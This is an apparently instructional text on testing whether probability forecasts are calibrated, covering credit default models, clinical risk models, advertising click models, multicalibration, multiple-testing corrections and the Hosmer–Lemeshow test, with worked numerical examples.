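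The ECB uses a Jeffreys test instead. The test starts from a standard distribution of possible values for the true PD, chosen to represent little prior knowledge. After D defaults among N borrowers, the updated distribution is a beta distribution with parameters D + ½ and N − D + ½. The p-value is the probability, under this distribution, that the true PD is no higher than the bank's forecast. A small p-value indicates that the forecast is too low.

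Tasche shows that the two methods give similar answers when there are enough defaults, but they can disagree when there are only a few. If four of the 100 borrowers default, the binomial p-value is 1.8% and the Jeffreys p-value is 0.8%, so only the Jeffreys test rejects the PD at the 1% level.

The ECB requires the test for every grade and for the whole portfolio. Running many tests raises the chance of at least one false alarm. For the whole portfolio, the test uses a single average PD, the same shortcut as using 47.5% for all forty forecasts. This shortcut makes little difference for a bank whose PDs are mostly a few per cent.

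Outsiders can do some of this checking too. *Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data* (2026), a European Banking Authority staff paper, notes that current disclosure rules require banks to compare their predicted default probabilities with observed default rates in a standard template.

### When no events happen

Portfolios of very safe borrowers often go a whole year without a default. If the forecasts are right, the chance of this is the product of all the values of 1 − p, which for small probabilities is about e^(−E), where E is the expected count. An expected count of 1 gives a 37% chance of no events, and an expected count of 3 gives 5%. No defaults is therefore evidence that the PDs were too high only if the lender expected about three or more. (For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the figure is about 3.7.)

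A lender can also calculate an upper limit for the true average probability when n cases produce no events. At 95% confidence, it is about 3/n. Suppose a bank gives 500 borrowers a PD of 0.2% and none default. The upper limit is 0.6%, so the result is compatible with a true PD three times the forecast. Zero defaults would count against a forecast of 1%, because at that PD the chance of no defaults among 500 borrowers is only 0.7%.

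The Jeffreys distribution gives a smaller upper limit for the same bank, about 0.4%. The data are identical, so the difference comes from the method, including the starting distribution. A bank that relies on the smaller figure should be ready to defend that choice.

When there are no defaults, the O/E ratio is zero. The usual confidence interval can't be computed because it requires the logarithm of that ratio. A binomial test for PDs that are too low always has a p-value of 1, so it can never reject them. The Jeffreys test can reject them at the 5% level, but only if the expected count was below about 0.002.

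### How many forecasts a check needs

The power of a test is the chance that it will detect an error of a given size. If the lender forecasts 5% and the true rate is 7%, the average z-score with 475 borrowers is 2. But the z-score varies around its average, so the lender would detect the error only about half the time.

For 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of forecasts needed is

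n = [(1.96√(p(1 − p)) + 0.84√(q(1 − q))) / (q − p)]²,

where p is the forecast and q is the true probability. The 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms, and the 0.84 raises the chance of detection from 50% to 80%.

| Forecast | True probability | Forecasts needed | Expected count | Average observed count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | about 1,860 | 186 | 223 |
| 10% | 15% | about 320 | 32 | 48 |
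| 5% | 7% | about 1,030 | 52 | 72 |
| 1% | 2% | about 980 | 10 | 20 |

Halving the error to be detected roughly quadruples the number of forecasts needed. If the forecast is 2% and the truth is 1%, the tester needs about 1,280 forecasts, compared with 980 if it is the other way around, because a higher forecast allows more chance variation. A one-sided test needs fewer forecasts, about 1,470 instead of 1,860 in the first row.

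The formula uses the normal approximation, so the last row is rough. With 980 forecasts of 1%, an exact test has a power of about 75%. When the forecasts differ, the tester can replace p(1 − p) and q(1 − q) with their averages over the portfolio. This gives a smaller answer than using the average forecast in the formula, just as the forty forecasts had a smaller standard deviation than the shortcut gave.

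### Sample sizes for clinical risk models

Medical researchers can plan a study's sample size for power or for precision, and *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* (Pavlou, Qu and colleagues, 2021) covers both. Planning for precision means choosing how narrow the confidence interval should be. It suits a researcher who wants to know how large a model's error is, since a hypothesis test may show only that the model is wrong.

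The older advice was to test a model on at least 100 patients who had the event and 100 who did not, or 200 of each to draw a calibration curve. This curve plots observed risk against predicted risk. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, consider these rules a starting point but recommend calculating the sample size for each model. They simulated 100 tests of a perfectly calibrated model for patients admitted to hospital with covid-19, each with 100 patients. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risks on the curves ranged from about 0 to 30%.

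For a real test of that model, they expected 43% of patients to get worse. They calculated the sample needed for each measure separately:

| Measure | Target width of 95% interval | Patients needed | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| O/E ratio | 0.22 | 423 | 182 |
| AUC | 0.1 | 347 | 149 |
| Calibration slope | 0.3 | 949 | 408 |

The calibration slope measures whether the forecasts are spread out correctly. It is 1 if they are, and below 1 if high forecasts are too high and low forecasts too low. Riley and colleagues advise using the largest of the calculated sample sizes, here 949. If 5% of patients are likely to have missing data, the study should recruit 999. Checking the total count therefore takes a relatively small sample, which may be less than half the size needed to examine calibration across the range of risk.

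Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, found the same pattern in simulated tests of a model for diagnosing blood clots in deep veins. With about 100 events, the interval for the AUC was only 0.09 wide on average, while the interval for the calibration slope was 0.46 wide. With 200 events, the slope's interval was still 0.33 wide on average.

These calculations treat the model's performance as known in advance, although the study's purpose is to measure it. In their 2025 paper, Sadatsafavi and colleagues replace each assumed value with a range of plausible values. Researchers can then choose a sample size that has, for example, a 90% chance of giving a narrow enough interval. They also consider how much a larger study would improve treatment decisions. For the covid-19 model, that approach required considerably fewer patients than estimating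 calibration precisely.

### Large portfolios and trivial gaps

Even a trivial error becomes statistically significant in a large enough portfolio, but the O/E ratio and its interval help a tester see that it is trivial. Suppose a card company gives five million customers a PD of 1%, and 50,600 default when it expected 50,000. The z-score is 2.7, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the O/E ratio is only 1.012, with a 95% interval from 1.003 to 1.021. If a bank gives 300 firms a PD of 1% and six default when it expected three, the z-score is 1.7, which is not significant, but the ratio is 2, with an interval from about 0.9 to 4.4.

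The card company has strong evidence of an error, but the error is too small to matter. The bank should collect more data before trusting its default probabilities, because its evidence of an error is weak but the error would matter a great deal if it is real.

A tester can decide in advance how large a gap would change a decision, then check whether the confidence interval for the ratio extends that far. The ECB's example of severe bias is one that could raise or lower a bank's risk-weighted exposure by 10% or more. That total determines how much capital the bank must hold, and a 1.2% error in default probabilities would normally change it by far less.

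## Choosing how to group the forecasts

A count check on a group of forecasts tests whether the forecast errors average zero within that group. A lender can check all its loans together to test the overall level of its probabilities, or check each region to test the level there. The same forecasts can pass one check and fail the other, so the tester has to decide which errors matter and choose groups in which those errors would not cancel.

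### Groups that use only what the forecaster knew

If each case has a weight w of 1 when it is in the group and 0 otherwise, the observed count minus the expected count is Σw(y − p), where y is the outcome (1 or 0) and p is the forecast. Suppose each p is the correct probability given everything the forecaster knew at the time. Then y − p averages zero given that knowledge. If that knowledge also determines w, then w(y − p) averages zero too, and so does the sum.

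Any grouping that depends only on information available when the forecasts were made is therefore fair. The tester can pick loans in one region, loans made in March, or loans with a forecast above 20%. Dawid set the same condition for choosing test days, and Belot (2013) describes a narrower version in which the choice depends only on past outcomes and the current forecast.

The argument fails if w depends on y. Among borrowers who defaulted, for example, any forecast below 1 would look too low.

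Some groupings depend on outcomes in less obvious ways. Suppose that in January a lender gives each of 2,000 borrowers a 5% probability of defaulting within the year, and 100 default, as expected. During the year 200 of the borrowers lose their jobs, and 60 of those 200 default. The expected count for this group was 10. The forecasts may still have been correct, because nobody knew in January who would lose a job.

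A tester may also have information that the forecaster lacked, such as another bank's records from before the forecast date. A gap in a group based on those records shows that the records would have improved the forecasts, but not that the forecaster misused the information they had.

Grouping by outcome can even make bad forecasts look better than the best possible ones. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated 10,000 values of a quantity that is only partly predictable. One forecaster knew everything predictable about it, and a second always added 2.5 to the first one's forecast. Over all cases, the first forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the second's was 6.96. On the largest 5% of the values, the second forecaster did better, with an error of 1.61 compared with 2.12. People make this mistake in public debate when they judge economists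 only by whether they predicted a crisis that happened.

*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) gives a simpler example from supermarkets. Every item that sold nothing on a given day had a sales forecast above zero, so a manager who looks only at those items will always find that the forecasts were too high.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, imagine ten days of rain forecasts for two cities. City A gets a forecast of 0.8 every day and has eight wet days, while city B gets 0.2 every day and has two. The mayor of A complains that the forecast chance of rain on A's dry days was much higher than on B's. That is true, but nobody could have identified the dry days in advance.

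### The whole set, probability bands, inputs and periods

Checking all the forecasts together gives the largest sample, so it is the most sensitive way to find an error that is similar everywhere. It is a poor test of anything else because, as Tichy points out, randomly shuffling the forecasts among the cases would leave the predicted total unchanged.

Grouping forecasts into bands by predicted probability tests calibration most directly, and it needs no data beyond the forecasts and outcomes. It can show, for example, that the high forecasts are too high and the low ones too low. But a forecaster who gives every case the same probability has only one band, and passes if that probability matches the overall frequency of the event.

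Grouping forecasts by a variable, such as region or credit score, reveals errors that a lender can trace and correct. This is especially useful for variables that the model leaves out. If a logistic regression includes a separate term for each region, its expected count normally equals the observed count in every region of the data used to fit it, so a test by region needs new cases.

Grouping by calendar period can reveal that a model is getting worse as it ages, which a total over several years may hide. The tester should fix the periods, such as calendar years, before looking at the defaults, because singling out the worst 18 months afterwards uses the outcomes to choose the group. Even with fixed periods, one bad year is weak evidence against the model if a shock such as a recession hit many borrowers at once.

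### When only grouping by region shows the error

Suppose a lender has 4,000 borrowers in two regions and uses two forecasts, 10% and 20%.

| Region | Forecast | Borrowers | Expected defaults | Observed defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 80 |
| North | 20% | 1,000 | 200 | 160 |
| South | 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 120 |
| South | 20% | 1,000 | 200 | 240 |

The forecasts predict 600 defaults in total, and 600 occur. The counts also match in both probability bands, with 200 defaults among the 2,000 borrowers forecast at 10% and 400 among the 2,000 forecast at 20%.

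In the North, however, the lender expected 300 defaults and saw 240. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.09 + 1,000 × 0.16), or 15.8, so the z-score is −3.8. In the South the lender expected 300 and saw 360, for a z-score of 3.8. A lender that set interest rates from these forecasts would overcharge northern borrowers and undercharge southern ones.

Splitting the Brier score into components would not reveal this as miscalibration. The forecasts already match the overall observed rate in both probability bands, so recalibration would change nothing and the miscalibration component is exactly zero. Using the correct rate for each region would improve the Brier score only from 0.125 to 0.124, which would count as better discrimination.

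### Sorting by a rival model

If another model exists, the tester can rank the cases by that model's forecasts and compare the tested model's expected count with the observed count in each part of the ranking. Suppose a lender is testing its model, and the other model uses payment records that the lender's model does not. If those records help predict default, defaults will probably exceed the lender's expected count among the cases with the highest forecasts from the other model.

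Two good models usually rank most cases similarly, so this grouping can look much like grouping by the model's own forecasts. Insurers often group by the ratio of the two forecasts instead, which puts the cases with the largest disagreements in the first and last groups. They call the resulting graph a double lift chart. Burning Cost (2026), a blog on insurance pricing, describes it as the standard tool among UK actuaries for deciding which of two models is right when they disagree.

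Verisk (2016), an insurance data company, explains the method in slides. The insurer divides the new model's prediction for each policy by the current premium, sorts the policies by this ratio, and splits them into groups with equal exposure (the amount of insurance provided). It then compares each group's actual claim costs with the model's predictions and the current premiums. Insurance Services Office's *And The Winner Is…?* (2018) specifies that the comparison use holdout data, meaning policies that the insurer did not use to build the model.

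The same method works for counts. In this invented example, two models forecast which of 3,000 policies will have a claim, and each group contains 1,000 policies.

| Model A's forecast relative to B's | Expected by A | Expected by B | Observed claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 60 | 100 | 95 |
| Middle third | 80 | 80 | 82 |
| Highest third | 100 | 60 | 63 |
| Total | 240 | 240 | 240 |

Both models predict the total correctly. Assuming the forecasts within each group are about equal, model A has z-scores of 4.7 in the lowest third and −3.9 in the highest, while model B's are −0.5 and 0.4. The insurer should prefer B. If the observed counts had been about 80 in every group, the average of the two models' forecasts would have been better than either.

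### Field-aware calibration in advertising

Online advertisers have a problem like the lender's, but with thousands of groups instead of two regions. A model may predict the overall click rate well while overestimating clicks on one advertisement and underestimating them on another.

*Field-aware Calibration* (Pan, Ao and colleagues, 2020) measures these errors with the field-level calibration error. A field is an input with separate categories, such as the website or the advertisement. The measure adds up the absolute gaps between observed and expected counts in each category, then divides by the total number of cases. For the two regions above, the result is (60 + 60) / 4,000 = 0.03. The paper's relative version divides each category's absolute gap by its observed count and averages the results, weighted by the number of cases. This gives 25% for the North, 17% for the South and 21% overall.

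They trained neural networks on five large datasets, choosing one field in each. They used 60% of the cases to train the model, 20% to adjust its forecasts and 20% to test them. One adjustment was Platt scaling, which corrects every forecast with a single curve and ignores the other inputs. Their own method, Neural Calibration, adds a second network that uses all the inputs. The table gives the relative field error for four of the datasets.

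| Dataset | Categories in the field | Original model | Platt scaling | Neural Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteo, ad clicks | 5,683 | 7.5% | 6.1% | 4.6% |
| Avazu, ad clicks | 4,737 | 12.9% | 15.2% | 10.9% |
| Tencent, ad clicks | about 100,000 | 27.1% | 25.7% | 22.9% |
| Porto Seguro, car insurance claims | 12 | 28.6% | 4.3% | 3.7% |

On the Criteo data, Neural Calibration reduced the field error by more than a third, but log loss fell only from 0.4547 to 0.4513 and the Brier score from 0.1474 to 0.1463. Retraining the original model on more data reduced log loss to 0.4516. An advertiser who looked only at log loss would have chosen the retrained model over Platt scaling, even though its field error was higher, at 7.1%.

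The insurance result is less favourable to field-aware methods. Platt scaling removed most of the error without using the field, so the original forecasts must have been wrong mainly in their general level. On the Avazu data, however, Platt scaling made the forecasts worse. Pan and colleagues had split those data by date, fitting the correction on two days and testing it on the following two.

These error measures ignore the sign of each gap, so chance pushes them above zero even when the forecasts are perfect, and pushes them higher in small groups. They therefore can't replace a significance test. If every case has a 10% chance and is forecast at 10%, the observed rate differs from 10% by an average of over 3 percentage points in a group of 50, but only about 0.3 in a group of 5,000. The Tencent test data average about 200 cases per advertisement, so chance probably accounts for part of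 the remaining 22.9%. In *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) warn that this bias can affect comparisons between social groups, because a minority may appear to get worse forecasts simply because it is smaller.

### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed a stricter standard called multicalibration. The tester specifies a collection of groups, which may overlap. In every group, the cases with a given forecast must have an average true probability within a small margin of that forecast. The lender with two regions is calibrated, but it is not multicalibrated if the collection includes the North and the South.

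The motivation for multicalibration was fairness. A bank could use a poor district's average repayment rate as the forecast for everyone who lives there. The forecasts would be calibrated for the district but too low for residents who were more likely than average to repay. Multicalibration protects those residents if the collection of groups includes one that identifies them.

The collection can't include every possible group, because a tester could then discredit almost any imperfect model by grouping the cases it got wrong (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024, *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*). Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore allow only groups that are large enough and that a simple calculation can identify from the data about each person, such as people who share a particular combination of four attributes.

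A multicalibration algorithm finds a group and forecast level where the average forecast differs from the observed rate, moves those forecasts towards that rate, and repeats until no large differences remain. This can provably produce multicalibrated forecasts without reducing accuracy, because removing an average error of d from a group lowers its expected Brier score by d².

#### How much data it needs

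*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (April 2026) proves that reducing multicalibration error to ε takes about 1/ε³ cases, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the number of groups can grow as ε shrinks. Ordinary calibration takes about 1/ε², as does multicalibration with a short, fixed list of groups. Halving the error therefore requires about eight times as much data if the number of groups can grow, and about four times as much in the other two cases.

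Adding groups requires comparatively few extra cases, because the number needed grows at most with the logarithm of the number of groups. Going from 100 groups to 10,000 at most roughly doubles it. Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) show in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* that the number of cases needed rises to about 1/ε⁴ if the forecasts must also give the right variance in every group. This extra requirement matters for forecasts of amounts, such as claim costs, but not for yes-or-no events, whose variance follows from the probability.

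These results are about building forecasts. A tester with existing forecasts and twenty named groups can check every group. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) shows that when there are too many groups to list, such as all the groups that a small decision tree could define, measuring the multicalibration error of existing forecasts can take more computation than producing new, multicalibrated ones.

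#### Whether it improves real forecasts

Hansen and colleagues ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine datasets, with 10 to 20 groups in each. They found that models that were well calibrated overall tended to be well calibrated within groups already. On tables of data about people, such as income and credit records, the algorithms did not improve the worst group's error for simple neural networks. They helped more with large image and language models, but standard corrections that ignore the groups sometimes did nearly as well.

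Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, report much larger gains from a method they developed at Meta. MCGrad fits a series of small decision trees to the forecast errors, using the original forecast as an extra input, so it can find groups without anyone specifying them. It repeats this until the log loss on a separate set of cases stops improving. On 11 public datasets, it reduced multicalibration error by 56% on average, compared with 10% for isotonic regression, a standard correction that uses only the forecast.

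The starting models may explain part of the disagreement. Tax and colleagues started from logistic regression, which misses many patterns that decision trees can find. MCGrad also improved the regression's log loss by 10%, so it was closer to replacing a weak model than to correcting a good one.

Tax and colleagues' results from Meta's systems are better evidence, because the models there were already in use. Live tests compared MCGrad with Platt scaling on 27 models, and MCGrad performed significantly better on 24. On another 120 models, the median calibration error fell by 54%, although it rose by at least 7% for the worst tenth. The researchers looked at some of the models that got worse and mostly blamed mistakes in how engineers had set up the data. These trials measured overall performance, so they show that the method is useful but not how much it improved forecasts for particular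 groups.

### Large groups or many groups

Smaller groups can reveal errors that cancel in a larger one, but they make an error common to all groups harder to detect. For example, the 2,000 borrowers with a forecast of 5% and a true probability of 7% gave a z-score of 4.1 as a single group. If we split them into ten groups of 200, each group has an expected count of 10 and an average observed count of 14. That gives a z-score of only about 1.3, so most of the groups would pass.

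In the example with two regions, the northern borrowers have a z-score of −3.8 as one group, but −2.1 and −3.2 when split by forecast. Since the lender overestimated the risk in both bands, splitting the group only weakened the evidence.

A tester can combine separate groups by adding up their squared z-scores. When the forecasts are right, the groups don't overlap, and the expected counts are not too small, this sum equals the number of groups on average. For ten groups, it then exceeds 18.3 only 5% of the time. Ten groups with z-scores of 1.8 or −1.8 would each pass alone, but their sum is 32.4, which is strong evidence that something is wrong.

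### Correcting for many tests

If the forecasts are right and a tester checks 20 separate groups at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. For 50 groups it is 92%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, tests each group at 5% divided by the number of groups, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5% even if the groups overlap.

| Groups tested | Level for each test | z-score needed (two-sided) |
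|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.96 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 2.81 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 3.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 4.06 |

The threshold rises slowly, but the correction still requires more data in each group. For an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 7% when the forecast is 5%, a single group needs about 1,030 borrowers. With ten groups, each needs about 1,700. A lender with 20,000 such borrowers can therefore check about eleven regions with that chance of detection, compared with nineteen if it ignored the correction.

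Holm's method gives the same protection and is slightly more powerful. With 20 groups, the tester compares the smallest p-value with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. A bank screening thousands of groups may prefer the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups. This suits a first search, when the bank will investigate each flagged group anyway.

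For heavily overlapping groups, simulation is more exact. Assuming the events are independent, the tester generates thousands of sets of outcomes from the forecasts, finds the largest z-score in each set, and checks how often it exceeds the largest one in the real data. To calculate their multicalibration error, Tax and colleagues find the range of forecasts within each group that has the largest gap between predicted and observed counts, then divide that gap by the standard deviation for the whole group. They report the highest value across all groups. Even with perfect forecasts, the value for one large group averages about 1.6, and the highest of many will be larger, so 2 is not a suitable threshold.

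The correction must cover every group the tester examined, including those left out of the final report. If an analyst tries 200 combinations of age, job and region but reports only that self-employed borrowers under 30 in the North defaulted more often than predicted, the correction must cover all 200. Although the lender knew each borrower's age, job and region in advance, the analyst used the outcomes to choose the group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe the same problem for an auditor who finds a group that did better than predicted. The model may have underestimated the group, or its members may have been lucky. The analyst can check whether chance explains the result by searching for groups in one half of the data and testing the chosen group on the other half. If only one group is tested on the second half, that test needs no correction.

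## Sorting forecasts by their own probability and reading the result

A tester ranks the cases from the lowest forecast probability to the highest, divides them into groups, and compares the expected and observed counts in each group. This can reveal large errors even when the expected and observed totals are equal.

Suppose a phone company forecasts the probability that each customer will cancel their contract within a year. It uses five probabilities, from 5% to 80%, and assigns each one to 100 customers.

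| Forecast | Expected cancellations | Observed cancellations | Difference | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 12 | +7 | 3.2 |
| 15% | 15 | 21 | +6 | 1.7 |
| 30% | 30 | 33 | +3 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 50 | 46 | −4 | −0.8 |
| 80% | 80 | 68 | −12 | −3.0 |
| Total | 180 | 180 | 0 | 0 |

The three lowest groups had 16 more cancellations than expected, and the two highest had 16 fewer. These errors offset each other, so a check of the total doesn't detect them. The company expected 180 cancellations, and 180 customers cancelled.

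The squared z-scores add up to 23.2. If the forecasts were right, this sum would approximately follow a chi-square distribution with five degrees of freedom, one for each group. It would exceed 11.1 about 5% of the time and 23.2 about once in 3,000 times. (The approximation overstates the evidence a little. In the lowest group, the exact chance of 12 or more cancellations is 0.4%, while a z-score of 3.2 suggests less than 0.1%.)

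The errors could cost the company money. If it offers an expensive discount to anyone whose forecast chance of leaving is at least 75%, all 100 customers in the top group will get it, although their true chance is probably about 68%.

### Why this order is a demanding test

Sorting by forecast groups cases using only the probabilities the forecaster stated. A lender whose forecasts fail in a group defined by another bank's records can object that it never had those records. A phone company can't make that objection if it gives each of 100 customers an 80% chance of leaving and only 68 leave.

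Sorting also spreads the expected counts as widely as possible, because no other 100 customers have a higher total forecast than the top 100, or a lower one than the bottom 100. If the company divided its customers at random, each group would have about 36 expected cancellations and about 36 actual ones, so all five groups would probably pass. After sorting, the forecasts imply 16 times as many cancellations in the top group as in the bottom one, but the actual ratio was less than 6.

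However, sorting cannot separate customers with the same forecast. It would miss an error like the one in the lender's two regions, where forecasts at every level were too high in the North and too low in the South.

Sorting creates no bias if the forecasts are calibrated, because a customer's rank depends only on the forecasts, not on the outcomes.

### Noise and the optimizer's curse

Random errors in the estimated probabilities create a gap between expected and observed counts once the forecasts are sorted. Suppose 1,000 customers each have a 10% chance of cancelling, but a model's estimates vary around 10% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. After sorting, the average forecast is about 12.8% in the top fifth and 7.2% in the bottom fifth. With 200 customers in each group, the expected counts are 25.6 and 14.4, but about 20 customers in each will cancel. The gap appears because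 sorting puts the overestimates at the top and the underestimates at the bottom, even though the errors average zero over all customers.

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. The Effective Altruism Forum's article *Optimizer's curse* quotes their simplest example, in which three options are each worth exactly zero. Each estimate is right on average and has a standard deviation of 1, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so someone who picks the option with the highest estimate will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives the everyday example of grocery store checkout lanes, where the one you choose tends to be slower than you expected.

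The size of the effect depends on how much the true probabilities differ between cases. Suppose they have a standard deviation of τ, the noise has a standard deviation of σ, and both are roughly normal. On average, only a fraction τ² / (τ² + σ²) of a forecast's distance from the mean is then real. If τ is 4 percentage points and σ is 2, the fraction is 0.8, so when a forecast is 10 points above the mean, the true probability is on average only 8 points above it. In a correction to some of their paper's numbers, Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm that the disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart.

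For the phone company, a straight line fitted to the five groups rises by about 0.74 percentage points of observed cancellations for each percentage point of forecast. If noise in the forecasts is the only reason this slope is below 1, about three quarters of the differences between the company's forecasts were real.

The remedy is to pull every estimate towards the mean, more strongly when the estimates are noisier. Smith and Winkler did this with Bayesian methods. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, describes an overlapping paper from a year later that also used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates from the data how far to pull. A forecaster who pulls by the right amount can issue calibrated forecasts from noisy evidence, so if the group with the highest forecasts has fewer events than predicted, the forecaster did not allow enough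 for noise.

Random errors do not always produce the pattern. Hoessly's forecasts contained random errors but stayed mostly calibrated because the true probabilities were spread evenly rather than clustered near the mean.

### Four patterns and their causes

The next table shows the same company forecasts with four different sets of outcomes, one for each common pattern. The "too extreme" column is the original example.

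| Forecast | Expected | All shifted | Too extreme | Too timid | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 | 36 |
| 15% | 15 | 23 | 21 | 8 | 36 |
| 30% | 30 | 41 | 33 | 25 | 36 |
| 50% | 50 | 62 | 46 | 55 | 36 |
| 80% | 80 | 87 | 68 | 91 | 36 |
| Total | 180 | 221 | 180 | 180 | 180 |

When the observed counts differ from the predictions in the same direction in every group, something has usually changed the overall frequency of the event. A rival may have cut its prices, or the company may count cancellations differently from the people who built the model. This error is easiest to detect in the total, which has a z-score of 4.6 even though no single group in the table has one above 2.5.

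Forecasts are too extreme when more events occur than predicted in the low-probability groups and fewer than predicted in the high-probability groups. In statistical models, the usual cause is overfitting, in which the model fits chance patterns in the data used to build it. Overconfident human forecasters make the same error.

Underconfident forecasts stay too close to the average. The model may leave out useful information, or its builders may have pulled the estimates too far towards the mean. Averaging several forecasters who know different things can also have this effect. These forecasts understate how well the forecaster can tell the cases apart, so correcting them makes them more useful.

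If the observed counts are flat, the forecasts did not separate the customers. The model may be mostly noise, or may rely on an input that no longer predicts anything. Someone may also have matched the forecasts to the wrong customers, which is worth checking first. The only possible correction is to give everyone 36%.

### The calibration intercept and slope

Two numbers summarise the first three patterns. They use the log odds of a probability, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 for 50%, about 1.39 for 80% and −2.94 for 5%. The tester fits a logistic regression to the outcomes:

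log odds of the event = a + b × log odds of the forecast.

Here a is the intercept, which should be 0, and b is the calibration slope, which should be 1. The slope is below 1 if the forecasts are too extreme, above 1 if they are not extreme enough, and 0 in the flat pattern.

To measure the overall level, the tester sets b to 1 and estimates only the intercept. The intercept is positive if the forecasts are too low on average and negative if they are too high, according to the manual for the R statistics package CalibrationCurves. It is zero whenever the predicted and observed totals match.

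| Pattern | Intercept with slope set to 1 | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| All shifted | 0.5 | 1 |
| Too extreme | 0 | 0.65 |
| Too timid | 0 | 1.5 |
| Flat | 0 | 0 |

The phone company's slope of 0.65 has a standard error of 0.08, so it is clearly below 1. When the tester estimates the slope and intercept together, the intercept is −0.16. The intercept applies to a forecast of 50%, where the log odds are zero, and lowers it to 46%, so its negative value does not mean that the forecasts were too high overall.

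The fitted equation also corrects the five forecasts, changing them to about 11%, 22%, 33%, 46% and 68%, which almost exactly match the observed rates. The order of the customers stays the same, so the AUC does not change.

This match is weak evidence that the correction will work, because the tester chose a and b to fit these outcomes. The company should apply the equation to next year's customers and run the check again. In an example from the CalibrationCurves manual, a logistic regression fitted to 1,000 simulated cases fits less well on 500 new cases from the same process. On the new cases, the slope is 0.82, with a 95% interval of 0.67 to 0.98, and the intercept with the slope set to 1 is 0.22.

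Sadatsafavi and Petkau (2023), in *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks*, are more lenient and accept a test on the same cases as an approximation if the tester made only a small change, such as a new intercept. The test can still reveal errors that the change could not remove, but it cannot test the overall level of the forecasts, because fitting a new intercept forces the total predicted and observed counts to match.

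A company with few events may do best by correcting only the intercept. Even with 180 cancellations, the phone company's slope has a 95% interval of about 0.50 to 0.79, and correcting with a slope estimated from a much smaller sample could make the forecasts worse.

### The Hosmer–Lemeshow test

The statisticians David Hosmer and Stanley Lemeshow introduced the best-known test for sorted forecasts in 1980. The tester usually cuts the ranking into ten groups of equal size, and calculates

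Σ (o − e)² / (n p̄(1 − p̄)),

where o and e are the observed and expected counts in a group, n is its size and p̄ is its average forecast. For the phone company, this is the same sum of squared z-scores as before, 23.2.

The number of degrees of freedom depends on whether the cases were used to fit the model. With g groups, *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (Henzi, Puke and colleagues, 2023) gives g for new cases and g − 2 for the cases used in fitting. Fitting brings the predicted and observed counts closer together, so the same gap is stronger evidence of an error in those cases than in new ones. Ebrahim and El-Kotory note that g − 2 comes from simulations and has no basis in classical theory.

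With ten groups, the 5% threshold is 18.3 for new cases and 15.5 for the original cases. A tester who uses 15.5 on new cases will reject correct forecasts about 11% of the time instead of 5%.

The test squares the gaps, so it doesn't show their direction. The phone company would get 23.2 whether its forecasts were too extreme or too moderate by the same amounts, so a tester should always also report the counts in each group.

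#### How much the choice of groups matters

Henzi and colleagues used data on 30,000 credit card holders in Taiwan in 2005, 22% of whom defaulted. They fitted a logistic regression to 12,000 of the customers, used another 12,000 to correct its forecasts, and tested the results on the remaining 6,000. They ran the Hosmer–Lemeshow test in 80 versions, with between 5 and 20 groups and five ways of placing the boundaries.

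For the uncorrected forecasts, every grouping gave a p-value close to zero. For one set of corrected forecasts, the p-values ranged from 0 to 0.91, so an analyst could have obtained almost any result by choosing the groups.

Some of this range comes from breaking the rule that groups must not depend on outcomes. The correction gave many customers identical forecasts, and two of the five methods ordered these tied customers by whether they had defaulted. Those two methods produced 19 of the 24 p-values below 0.05. Two other methods, which kept tied customers together in groups of roughly equal size, never gave a p-value below 0.15.

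The problem remains without those methods. The fifth method used groups that each covered an equal range of probabilities, and its p-values ran from 0.00 to 0.77 depending on the number of groups. Such groups can contain very few customers, which makes the chi-square approximation unreliable.

A tester can prevent most of this by fixing the number of groups, their boundaries and the treatment of ties before seeing any outcomes. Each group also needs enough expected events and non-events. Five groups are reasonable for 500 customers, while two million mortgages would support hundreds. Statisticians have also developed three methods that do not require the tester to choose groups.

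### Running totals

One method is to keep a running total of observed minus expected counts, going from the lowest forecast to the highest. For the phone company, the totals are +7, +13, +16, +12 and 0. In *Plots of the cumulative differences between observed and expected values*, Tygert (2020) recommends plotting the running total against the share of cases counted so far.

The slope of this plot shows the size of the error. Over the 100 customers with the lowest forecasts, the total rises by 7, so those forecasts were 7 percentage points too low on average. Over the 100 with the highest forecasts, it falls by 12, so those were 12 points too high on average. An arch means the forecasts are too extreme, and a valley means they are not extreme enough. The line keeps rising if the forecasts are too low in every group, and keeps falling if they are too high in every group.

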